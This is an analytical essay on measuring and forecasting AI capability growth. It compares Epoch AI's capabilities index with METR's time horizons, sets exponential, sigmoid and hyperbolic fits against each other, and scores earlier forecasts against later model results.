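Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 led the table in June 2026 with 162.5 points and a 90% interval from 159 to 166. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, a dashboard last updated in December 2025, gives a rate of 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18, so the two rates are compatible.

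Epoch AI dates the start of the faster growth to April 2024, when the rate rose by about 90%. In the original units, it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 a year, a factor of 1.95. This is just short of the factor of 2 that *Rosetta Stone* uses as its threshold for detecting an acceleration. When *Rosetta Stone* tested its detection method on artificial data in which growth never sped up, the method still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

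The mix of benchmarks changed at about the same time as the trend. More than half of the benchmarks in the original work date from April 2024 or later, and many of these test programming, mathematics or long tasks with tools. If models improved fastest at such tasks, adding these benchmarks could make the index rise faster even if progress on other tasks had not sped up. When the team dropped benchmarks at random, the average growth rate barely changed. But random removal leaves the mix of subjects roughly as it was, so this check cannot rule out the explanation.

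Epoch AI also looked for the acceleration in other measures, including METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. This makes a real acceleration in programming more likely, but it is weak evidence about abilities that neither measure covers.

For its forecast, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a single straight line to the leading models, which gives growth of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Three more years at this rate lead to about 4.4 units in October 2028, or roughly 190 points on the published index. To give this number a meaning, the team compared its capability values with METR's time horizons and found that

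$$\text{horizon in minutes} \approx e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

Each extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so at 0.55 units a year the horizon doubles about every four months. The team forecasts a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

These weeks are 168 hours long, so readers can easily mistake them for working weeks. At the slowest growth rate in the interval, GPT-5 would rise from 2.65 to 4.0 units in three years, which the formula converts to about 440 hours, or 2.6 weeks. The upper end of the interval uses the same conversion, so its 17 weeks are about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work.

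The same arithmetic shows that the interval covers only the uncertainty in the slope of the line. It leaves out the error in converting capability to hours, even though the team fitted the conversion formula to models with horizons of at most a few hours and applied it to horizons hundreds of times longer. It also leaves out the chance that the trend will change. The team calls its forecast naive because it ignores the causes of the trend. Slower growth in computing power could hold back progress, and AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up.

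### The same results as a straight line and as an exponential

The charts of the ECI and METR's time horizon show nearly the same thing, even though the ECI has risen in nearly a straight line since late 2024 and the time horizon has risen exponentially. People sometimes cite the first chart as evidence of steady progress and the second as evidence of explosive progress. Three models from 2025 illustrate the similarity. The horizons are METR's estimates from its original suite.

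| Model | Share of METR's tasks solved | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 66% | 94 minutes | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | about 70% | 138 minutes | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 75% | 289 minutes | 150.0 |

From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the share of solved tasks rose by only nine percentage points, but the time horizon roughly tripled. Depending on which of these measures we plot, we could conclude that a year of enormous spending bought very little or that capability tripled.

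The difference comes from how task lengths are spread across the suite. If a test has ten tasks, and each takes people twice as long as the one before, then each additional task a model solves adds ten percentage points to its score and doubles its horizon. METR's suite is similar, because its tasks range from seconds to many hours. In the table, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to five or six percentage points.

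The *Rosetta Stone* formula also implies that the horizon rises exponentially if $C$ rises in a straight line. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 index points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon when the ECI launched. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months, so the two charts don't contradict each other.

Whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially therefore depends on the scale used to measure them. Changing the scale doesn't affect the order of models or a prediction that a model will pass a particular test by a particular date, but it can change whether progress appears to be speeding up. For example, constant growth in index points is accelerating growth when measured in hours gained per year.

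### Whether capability has a natural unit

Physicists can say that two intervals of ten degrees are equal because a theory connects temperature to other quantities. No such theory exists for general capability, so there is no comparable basis for calling one of these scales the right one. Most people can tell a good cook from a poor one, but nobody could show that the step from poor to good is twice the step from good to excellent. The argument against a natural unit of AI capability is that tests can likewise rank models, but the size of the gaps between them depends on how the researcher turns scores into a scale.

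In the ECI, the logistic curve determines how much each rise in a benchmark score counts. At a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.4 units, but a rise from 88% to 98% counts as 1.9, nearly five times as much. *Rosetta Stone* also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the two rises count equally. The line fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.8% of their variation compared with 86.4%, so the data do not show which set of intervals is correct. The choice probably makes little difference for most models, because they took several tests and some of their scores fall in the middle range, where the two curves are similar. It matters more for a model that is near the top of almost every test it took, as the newest models often are.

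Supporters of time horizons can reply that an hour of human work at least means something outside the test. A two-hour task takes up twice as much of an employee's day as a one-hour task, and the scale has a true zero. A reader needs no theory of intelligence to understand the claim that AI can now do tasks twice as long as it could last year.

This reply works for task length but not for capability. METR's task-length estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released about ten weeks earlier. If hours measured capability directly, that one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. The ECI shows the same update as a gain of 5 points, or about four months of progress at the usual rate, which seems far more plausible.

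The exponential growth may also come partly from how the time people need for a task rises with its complexity. A large job usually consists of several smaller jobs, which consist of still smaller ones, so each added level of complexity multiplies the time the job takes. If the complexity that models can handle increased steadily, their horizons in hours would then grow exponentially. Doubling a model's horizon also doesn't make it twice as useful. A person who supervises it may have to step in half as often, but will have about twice as much work to check each time.

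Hours are therefore the better unit for judging which tasks someone could hand to an AI, as Kwa and colleagues do in their forecast about month-long software tasks. But measurements in hours don't support the claim that AI is becoming exponentially more intelligent.

### What a single number can predict

The index has no natural unit, but it is useful because models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated. A model that beats another at mathematics will usually beat it at programming and science questions too. Epoch AI says that the ECI predicts benchmark performance well, and the figures largely support this. Using one capability value per model, the *Rosetta Stone* formula explains on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The fit is this good partly because the same scores were used to estimate the capability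 values.

The comparison with METR's time horizons is a better test because the horizons weren't used to build the index. The team fitted the conversion formula to about 60% of the models in METR's data and checked it on the rest. The capability values explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison was 62%. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model, which is surprising because METR's tasks also mostly involve software. A single benchmark can be misleading for many reasons, and combining dozens cancels out some of the errors.

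A combined index also reduces the influence of any one famous test that developers may have prepared their models for. The team estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that AI companies report in their own publications and from benchmarks that they don't. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, which is less than three months of progress, and the difference could have been due to chance.

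A single number is therefore a sensible starting point for roughly predicting how a new model will do on a test it has not taken. It works best when the test resembles those already in the index.

### What an average hides

The following invented example has two models with the same average score:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 90% | 50% |
| Mathematics | 80% | 60% |
| Reading charts and images | 60% | 80% |
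| Giving advice in long conversations | 50% | 90% |
| **Average** | **70%** | **70%** |

If the four tests have the same difficulty and slope, the ECI's formula also gives the two models the same capability score, even though a software company and a telephone helpline should choose different models.

The average can also mislead readers about progress. Suppose the developer of Model A releases a new version that scores 98% in programming and 92% in mathematics, with the other two results unchanged. The average rises from 70% to 75%. A reader who sees only the average might expect better advice in long conversations, where the model has not improved. *Rosetta Stone* acknowledges that its selection of benchmarks is probably biased towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and the tests leave out much economically useful work.

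Real models differ in similar ways, though the differences are smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability value predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models have to work out where photographs were taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly identical ECI values, but METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 about twice GPT-5's time horizon on the original suite. Some of this gap may be noise, since METR's confidence intervals are wide, but it is still what one would expect if Anthropic had concentrated on programming.

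### One general factor or several

Psychologists faced a similar problem with intelligence tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this with a general factor, an underlying ability that contributes to performance on all the tests. If language models had such a factor, the ECI would estimate it, and a rise in the index would be evidence of improvement even in areas that no benchmark covers.

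The benchmark data give some support to this idea. The *Rosetta Stone* paper cites an analysis by Greg Burnham of essentially the same scores, in which two components explained most of the differences between models. The larger one corresponds roughly to the ECI. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

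However, a component shared by all the tests does not have to be an ability. Among children aged 4 to 14, for example, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed would correlate strongly. A statistical program would find one dominant factor behind them, which would mostly be age. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that scale, meaning the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in a model, has a similar effect on language model scores. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so scores on different tests would correlate even if the underlying abilities were quite separate.

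Kearns tested this on results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, using the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. A standard factor analysis, which ignores the size of the language models, produced a dominant factor that appeared to stand in for size. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several capabilities, these capabilities influence the scores, and the scores are assumed to contain measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the structured capabilities model fitted the data better on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity. It also predicted scores on tests outside the fitted data more accurately than a rival method that derives capabilities from scores without allowing for measurement error.

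These results favour several capabilities over one general factor, but they come from a single collection of reasoning puzzles. The models at the top of the ECI may also differ less in size than those on a public leaderboard, so size may explain less of the variation in their scores. Whether the common factor is intelligence or size matters little for prediction, as long as developers keep improving their models in ways that raise all the scores together.

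That condition may hold less well than it used to. Making a model larger tends to help with most tasks, whereas reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics problems may help mainly with those. If developers rely more on such targeted training, the index could keep rising at 14 points a year while becoming a worse guide to untested abilities. Epoch AI could detect this in its own data, because models' actual scores would differ more from the scores its formula predicts.

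## Which curves fit the data

Even if we accept METR's time horizons as they stand, extrapolating them requires choosing a curve. An exponential, a sigmoid and a curve that grows faster than any exponential can all fit the same points closely but give very different forecasts.

### Why the early part of a sigmoid looks exponential

Suppose one time horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every four months indefinitely, while another starts with nearly the same value and growth rate but follows a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 hours.

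| Months | Exponential (hours) | Sigmoid (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 13.8 |
| 24 | 64 | 39 |
| 32 | 256 | 72 |

After 16 months, the exponential and the sigmoid differ by 14%. They differ by a factor of two after about 27 months, when the exponential reaches 100 hours and the sigmoid reaches 50 hours, its inflection point. Confidence intervals for METR's horizons often extend by a factor of two in each direction, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a study by the statistician Alexander Barry. A single LLM's horizon therefore couldn't reveal the slowdown until it was well under way. Horizons from a series of LLMs provide more information, but an exponential fitted to the sigmoid's early values would match part of the slowdown with a slightly longer doubling time.

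Knowing that a curve must eventually bend doesn't help much in predicting when it will. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of UN projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN has repeatedly predicted that the decline would flatten out, but the rates have kept falling at the same pace.

### A sigmoid that bends in June 2025

Kwa and colleagues had fitted a sigmoid to METR's data and reported an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues did the same in February 2026 with 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their sigmoid has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, so by their fit, growth had been slowing for eight months when they published. The preprint's title was a question, while the conference version is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.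 The stated aim of both versions is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous alternative.

Ge and colleagues also propose an explanation. They treat a model's horizon as the product of a base capability, which comes from training on large amounts of text, and a reasoning capability, which comes from later training to work through problems at length:

$$h = \gamma_1 \cdot B(d) \cdot \big(1 + \gamma_2 R(d)\big)$$

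Here $d$ is the release date, $B$ (base capability) and $R$ (reasoning) are both sigmoids, and $R$ applies only to models that use reasoning. If a model could handle 10-minute tasks without reasoning and reasoning multiplied this by six, its horizon would be an hour. In the fit, base capability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026. On this account, growth looked exponential for so long because reasoning began to rise quickly just as base capability was levelling off.

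They support this with a proof that a product of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing until it passes the last one and then levels off. But the proof covers only plain sigmoids, and on a logarithmic chart their product can only get flatter, whereas METR's line has become steeper since 2024. The fitted model can reproduce the steeper line because reasoning enters as 1 plus a sigmoid, so its contribution starts near zero and then rises quickly.

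### What the error figures compare

Ge and colleagues measured how closely each curve follows the data by its mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the predicted and measured horizons:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 |
| Product of two sigmoids | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Product of two flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 |
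| Product of two exponentials | 2,874.67 |

In the table, the single sigmoid has a twelfth of the error of METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't fair, because they and METR fitted the curves in different ways. They chose the single sigmoid to minimise exactly this error, whereas METR minimised the squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. The product models maximise the likelihood of the individual task results. All the curves were also judged on the data used to fit them, which favours curves with more adjustable parameters.

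The product of two exponentials in the last row becomes METR's curve when the contribution of reasoning shrinks to zero, so with the same fitting method its error could not be noticeably larger than that of METR's curve. In the table, it is more than eight times as large. The figures therefore depend at least as much on the fitting method as on the shape of the curve.

Squared error in raw minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Suppose a curve predicts 8 minutes for an old model with a horizon of 4 minutes, and 176 minutes for a new one with a horizon of 160. The first prediction is off by a factor of two and the second by only 10%, but the squared errors are 16 and 256, so the error on the new model counts 16 times as much. If the errors are computed on logarithms instead, the error on the old model counts about 50 times as much as the error on the new one. A sigmoid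 fitted to raw minutes can therefore have a very low error if it follows the handful of models from late 2024 and 2025, whose horizons rose in roughly a straight line.

A logarithmic scale suits these data better, because METR's estimates are uncertain by a factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes. According to the errors in the table, the sigmoid typically misses by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 alone runs from 68 to 281 minutes, so the sigmoid's advantage is far smaller than the uncertainty in the newest measurements.

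The same mismatch has elsewhere led to the opposite conclusion, an imminent singularity instead of an imminent plateau. In *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, LessWrong user Valentin2026 found that a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, fit METR's data better than an exponential. A commenter noticed that the code fitted the hyperbola to raw values and the exponential to logarithms. *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model*, a reply that examines the code, finds the reverse.

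### How the plateau fared against later models

The sigmoid fitted by Ge and colleagues implies a maximum horizon, equal to twice the curve's value at its inflection point. The paper doesn't report this maximum, but its other figures give an upper bound. The mean squared error is 27.37 over 15 models, so the curve can't miss any model by more than about 20 minutes. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point and had a horizon of 138 minutes, which means the curve was at no more than 158 minutes on that date. Since the curve had already passed half its maximum, the maximum must be below 5.3 hours. Interpolating between o3 and GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 114 minutes at the inflection point, so the maximum is more likely to be 3.8 hours.

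Claude Opus 4.5 is the easiest model to compare, because METR tested it on the original suite, which it used for models released up to November 2025. The model's horizon of 289 minutes (4.8 hours) is above the likely ceiling but below the highest possible one, and its confidence interval starts at 110 minutes, so the result is inconclusive.

METR measured later models on Time Horizon 1.1, which gave higher values for most recent models. Of the models compared earlier, GPT-5 gained the most, at 55%. Raising the highest possible ceiling by the same percentage gives 8.2 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeds this, at 11 hours and 59 minutes, but Barry found that its horizon drops to 7 hours and 11 minutes if he counts only the tasks METR has kept private. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning research problems in RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor.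 Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the drop mainly shows how much a small number of tasks can matter. Whatever caused the drop, Opus 4.6 alone is not enough to rule out the plateau.

The single sigmoid with an inflection point in June 2025 was wrong. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of 16 hours or more makes the plateau it predicted very hard to defend. Barry's alternative fits of the success curve lower recent horizons by up to 35%, which would still leave Mythos above 10 hours. According to the press report that Faisal relayed, leading models were finishing tasks of about a working week by November 2026, nearly five times the adjusted ceiling.

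The slower exponential, which extrapolates the long-run trend, was also too low over this period. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 138 minutes gives 5.6 hours in May 2026, or 8.7 hours after the same 55% adjustment for the new suite. Mythos reached roughly twice the adjusted figure.

The two-component model is harder to test because its forecast, according to Ge and colleagues, stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levels off only afterwards. Most results published so far therefore can't be used to distinguish the two. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is evidence against a plateau that began in the summer, though METR had changed its tasks again by then.

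Continued growth would not refute the general idea of stacked sigmoids, because its supporters could always add a third component. The idea therefore makes no forecast until someone specifies when the next component will arrive. Ge and colleagues accept this, and write that the question becomes whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which can be answered only with knowledge of the field. The air speed record shows how such a sequence can end. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, its last technology, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since because nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop anything better.

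### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) avoids mismatched fitting methods by estimating everything in one Bayesian model. In this model, each AI has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, plus a random amount, since two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Ability follows one of four curves over time. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve speeds up, a power law can speed up or slow down, and an S-curve levels off.

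On data that end with GPT-5.2, all four curves fit about equally well. Moss compared how accurately they predict results left out of the fit, and the differences were too small to favour any of them. Their forecasts do differ. The table shows when each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% ranges in brackets. Some forecasters use the 125-year horizon as a threshold for fully automated programming.

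| Ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

For month-long tasks, the three curves without a ceiling give dates within ten months of each other, and their ranges overlap. Someone who has ruled out a plateau on other grounds can therefore make a reasonable forecast for the next year or two without knowing the curve's exact shape. For the 125-year threshold, the gap grows to two and a half years. The S-curve's dates differ from the rest from the start, and the data available to Moss gave no reason to reject it. Moss acknowledges that the ranges are too narrow because the model treats the human times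 as exactly known.

A METR researcher replied that METR has data going back to 2019 and that the more strongly curved shapes would probably fit the older models badly. Moss then refitted the four curves to all available models and again found little difference between them. But smooth curves of any kind fit poorly around a visible kink in the data. Tomas Korenblit then fitted a line that can bend once. It fit best with the bend in early 2024, after which ability rose more than seven times as fast. In the mix of this line and a straight one that predicted best, the bent line got 64% of the weight, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win."

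The straight line on METR's chart so far is not an artefact of how METR converts difficulty into hours. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by letting the link between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans follow almost any rising shape. When they then plotted ability without converting it back to hours, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. But they see no reason why the same link should hold for tasks longer than those now in the suite, so a later jump in horizons might come from the tasks and not from the AIs.

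### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also claims that METR overstates horizons at 80% success by about a factor of ten, because METR's figure is for a task of average difficulty for its length, while a user faces a random task of that length. Suppose a model solves an average one-hour task 80% of the time. Its success rate might rise to 97% on a much easier one-hour task and fall to 35% on one that is harder by the same amount. These rates average only 66%, because success can rise by at most 20 points but can fall much further. To average 80%, the tasks must be shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, while Moss calculates 0.8 minutes for a random task.

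METR's researchers replied that their calculation already includes this effect. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones, so differences in difficulty flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. Their figures for Claude Opus 4.5 support this, since METR's 80% horizon is 42 minutes, well below the 110 minutes Moss's model gives for a task of average difficulty, though above the 5 minutes it gives for a random one. Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's method as measuring the average task.

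Barry built his own Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. He thinks they differ because many of METR's task lengths are only estimates. If an expert guesses one hour for a task that takes five, Moss's model treats it as an unusually hard one-hour task and so estimates a very large variation in difficulty.

Horizon estimates also depend on the curve fitted to each AI's results. In METR's study, Barry counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved by Opus 4.6, though it had actually failed some. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it and raise the success rate it predicts on long tasks. Most of the reasonable alternatives Barry tried also lowered recent 50% horizons and raised 80% horizons,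 so METR's 80% figures are more likely to be somewhat too low than ten times too high. Even on Moss's figures, AIs would reach 80% success on month-long tasks 11 months later on the quadratic curve and 20 months later on the straight line.

### Whether growth is faster than exponential

Growth can speed up without being faster than exponential. If the doubling time drops from seven months to four and stays there, a logarithmic chart shows two straight lines with a bend between them. Growth faster than exponential requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. If every doubling takes four months, ten fit into the same period, which is about a thousandfold increase.

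Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. The timelines model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets. At the default of 0.92, each doubling is a little easier than the last, and superintelligence arrives in July 2034. Raising the setting to 1 moves that date to after 2045.

The main theoretical argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI able to do every task people can do, however long, with at least 80% success would have an infinite 80% time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity in finite time, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point be faster than exponential.

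One objection is that long tasks are hard partly because they have many steps. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal error at each step, it has an even chance of finishing about 700 steps. Halving the error rate doubles this to about 1,400, but the number stays finite unless errors disappear. If the error rate halved at regular intervals, the number of steps would grow only exponentially. Supporters can answer that people often make mistakes but notice and fix them, so they can still finish projects that last years, and that an AI might learn to do the same. Even if that is right, the argument doesn't show when this would happen, and horizons could double at a constant rate until they had passed every task length that matters.

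*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes an empirical case with a different measure. It compares AIs with the people who attempted METR's tasks and looks for the task length at which the two are equally reliable. On shorter tasks the AI succeeds more often, and on longer ones the people do. If $a$ is the height of each success curve and $b$ its steepness, the two curves cross at

$$\log t^* = \frac{a_{\text{AI}} - a_{\text{human}}}{b_{\text{AI}} - b_{\text{human}}}$$

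The point where the AI's curve crosses the human one moves towards infinity as their slopes become equal. For GPT-5, the crossing was at 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. Horizons measured by this crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. For these horizons, a statistical comparison that penalises extra parameters gave a hyperbola 99% of the weight and an exponential 1%. For METR's 50% horizon, it slightly favoured the exponential, with 55% of the weight.

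The new measure is easy to overinterpret. METR considers its human success rates unreliable because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The curve fitted to those rates implies 22% success on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on month-long ones, so an AI could beat "human level" at a month while failing 96% of the time. According to an addendum to the essay, Claude Opus 4.5's success curve was already about as flat as the human one, which would make its horizon nearly infinite on the new measure, while METR measured less than five hours. The essay also cautions that the result of the statistical comparison depends on which early models are excluded. The hyperbola may reflect the measure more than the models, since the choice of scale affects whether progress appears to speed up.

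Epoch AI tested how well several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found the acceleration in the ECI and in two of its three other measures. This is good evidence that progress sped up, but the cause could have been a single improvement in training, such as the step to reasoning models, which would not necessarily make each later doubling faster. Korenblit's bend in early 2024 suggests the same pattern, but it comes some months before the first reasoning model, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed.

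Evidence that the doubling time keeps shrinking is much weaker. When Moss fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, the data barely constrained that date. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was 3.6 months (about 110 days), longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models released since 2024. Under hyperbolic growth, it should have become shorter, but METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, which could hide a difference of that size.

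## How earlier forecasts turned out

Several curves fit the old data about equally well, so a better test is to compare forecasts published in advance with the results. Some forecasts were about the level of a trend a year or so ahead, some were about when models would saturate a benchmark, and others were about effects outside the tests, such as revenue or the automation of research. Accuracy differed a good deal among these three kinds.

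### One year of the doubling trend

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), citing Nature, gave a doubling time of only three months for 2024.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. If horizons doubled every seven months, a model released a year later would reach 60 × 2^(12/7) minutes, or about 3.3 hours. Doubling every four months would give 8 hours, and every three months would give 16. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. Two other pairs of models released about a year apart allow the same check.

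| Start | A year later | At 7 months | At 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 40 minutes | GPT-5.2 | 2.2 hours | 5.3 hours | about 6 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | about 12 hours |
| o3, 121 minutes | Claude Mythos Preview | 6.6 hours | 16 hours | at least 16 hours |

In every row, the measured time horizon was at least 2.4 times what seven-month doubling predicted. For Opus 4.6 alone, this could be measurement error, because its confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours and seven-month doubling from the top of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval, 106 minutes, would give 5.8 hours. Measurement error is less likely to have skewed all three pairs in the same direction, although the pairs cover overlapping periods and METR used many of the same tasks for them.

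The forecast for month-long tasks now looks too cautious as well. According to Infobae, METR calculated that models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the press reports of November 2026 are right and leading models are at about 40 hours, they need only two more doublings. Even if growth immediately slowed back to one doubling every seven months, models would reach 167 hours in early 2028.

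*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November does not show a slowdown yet, but the forecast could still prove correct.

Over one year, forecasters who extended the exponential trend did better than those who predicted a plateau, and those who used the recent growth rate also came close to the actual amount of growth.

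### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

Choosing between the long-run and the recent growth rate is difficult even for an experienced forecaster. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra added a little in case growth had sped up.

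Within weeks METR published a noisy estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and raised her guess to over 100 hours. She didn't take METR's estimate literally, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months.

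Cotra's other reason was that long projects may be easier for AI than their length suggests. Several people can usefully share the work of a month-long project, unlike the work of fixing one bug. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide a much larger project among the others. Time horizons, measured by how long one person would need, might then rise sharply. Cotra doubted this would work fully, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

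The year isn't over, but Cotra's forecasts can be roughly checked. Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that can finish tasks of about a working week. If the horizon was 40 hours in November and doubles every 3.6 months, it would be about 50 hours at the end of December. That is twice Cotra's January forecast and half her revised one. She would have got about 48 hours if she had extended Opus 4.5's five hours at a four-month doubling time. The comparison is imprecise because METR changed its tasks, but it suggests that Cotra first gave the recent trend too little weight and then reacted too strongly to a single model.

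### Benchmark scores for 2025

The AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with the results. On RE-Bench, one of the five, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the level of human experts, though scores can exceed 1.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
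|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. On the logistic scale that the ECI uses, the forecasters expected an advance of about 1.1 units on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The actual advance was half as large on SWE-bench Verified and nearly twice as large on Cybench. These errors partly cancelled out when averaged across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, where the average advance was 1.4 units and the forecasters expected 1.1. This is a reason to forecast an average of many benchmarks rather than any single one.

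The forecasters' explanations help account for the errors. On Cybench, some had argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on hacking tests. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters pointed out that companies were training their models specifically for this benchmark, and that scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they are on the steep part of the S-curve.

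That last argument predicted saturation too early. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecast of 88% required one model to do slightly better than all of them combined. The earlier trend contains little information about the last few hard or faulty problems.

It is just as hard to predict when scores on a benchmark will start to rise. Second Thoughts notes that someone in 2013 might have used the trend to estimate speech-recognition scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading-comprehension scores would rise quickly after 2016. More recently, ARC-AGI-2 scores went from 3% to near the maximum in 16 months. Once models have begun to solve a benchmark, a forecaster can therefore say with some confidence that it will saturate, but not in which year.

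The accuracy of respondents' benchmark forecasts also didn't show whose AGI forecasts were right. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected this later. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently.

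### Revenue, risk and public concern

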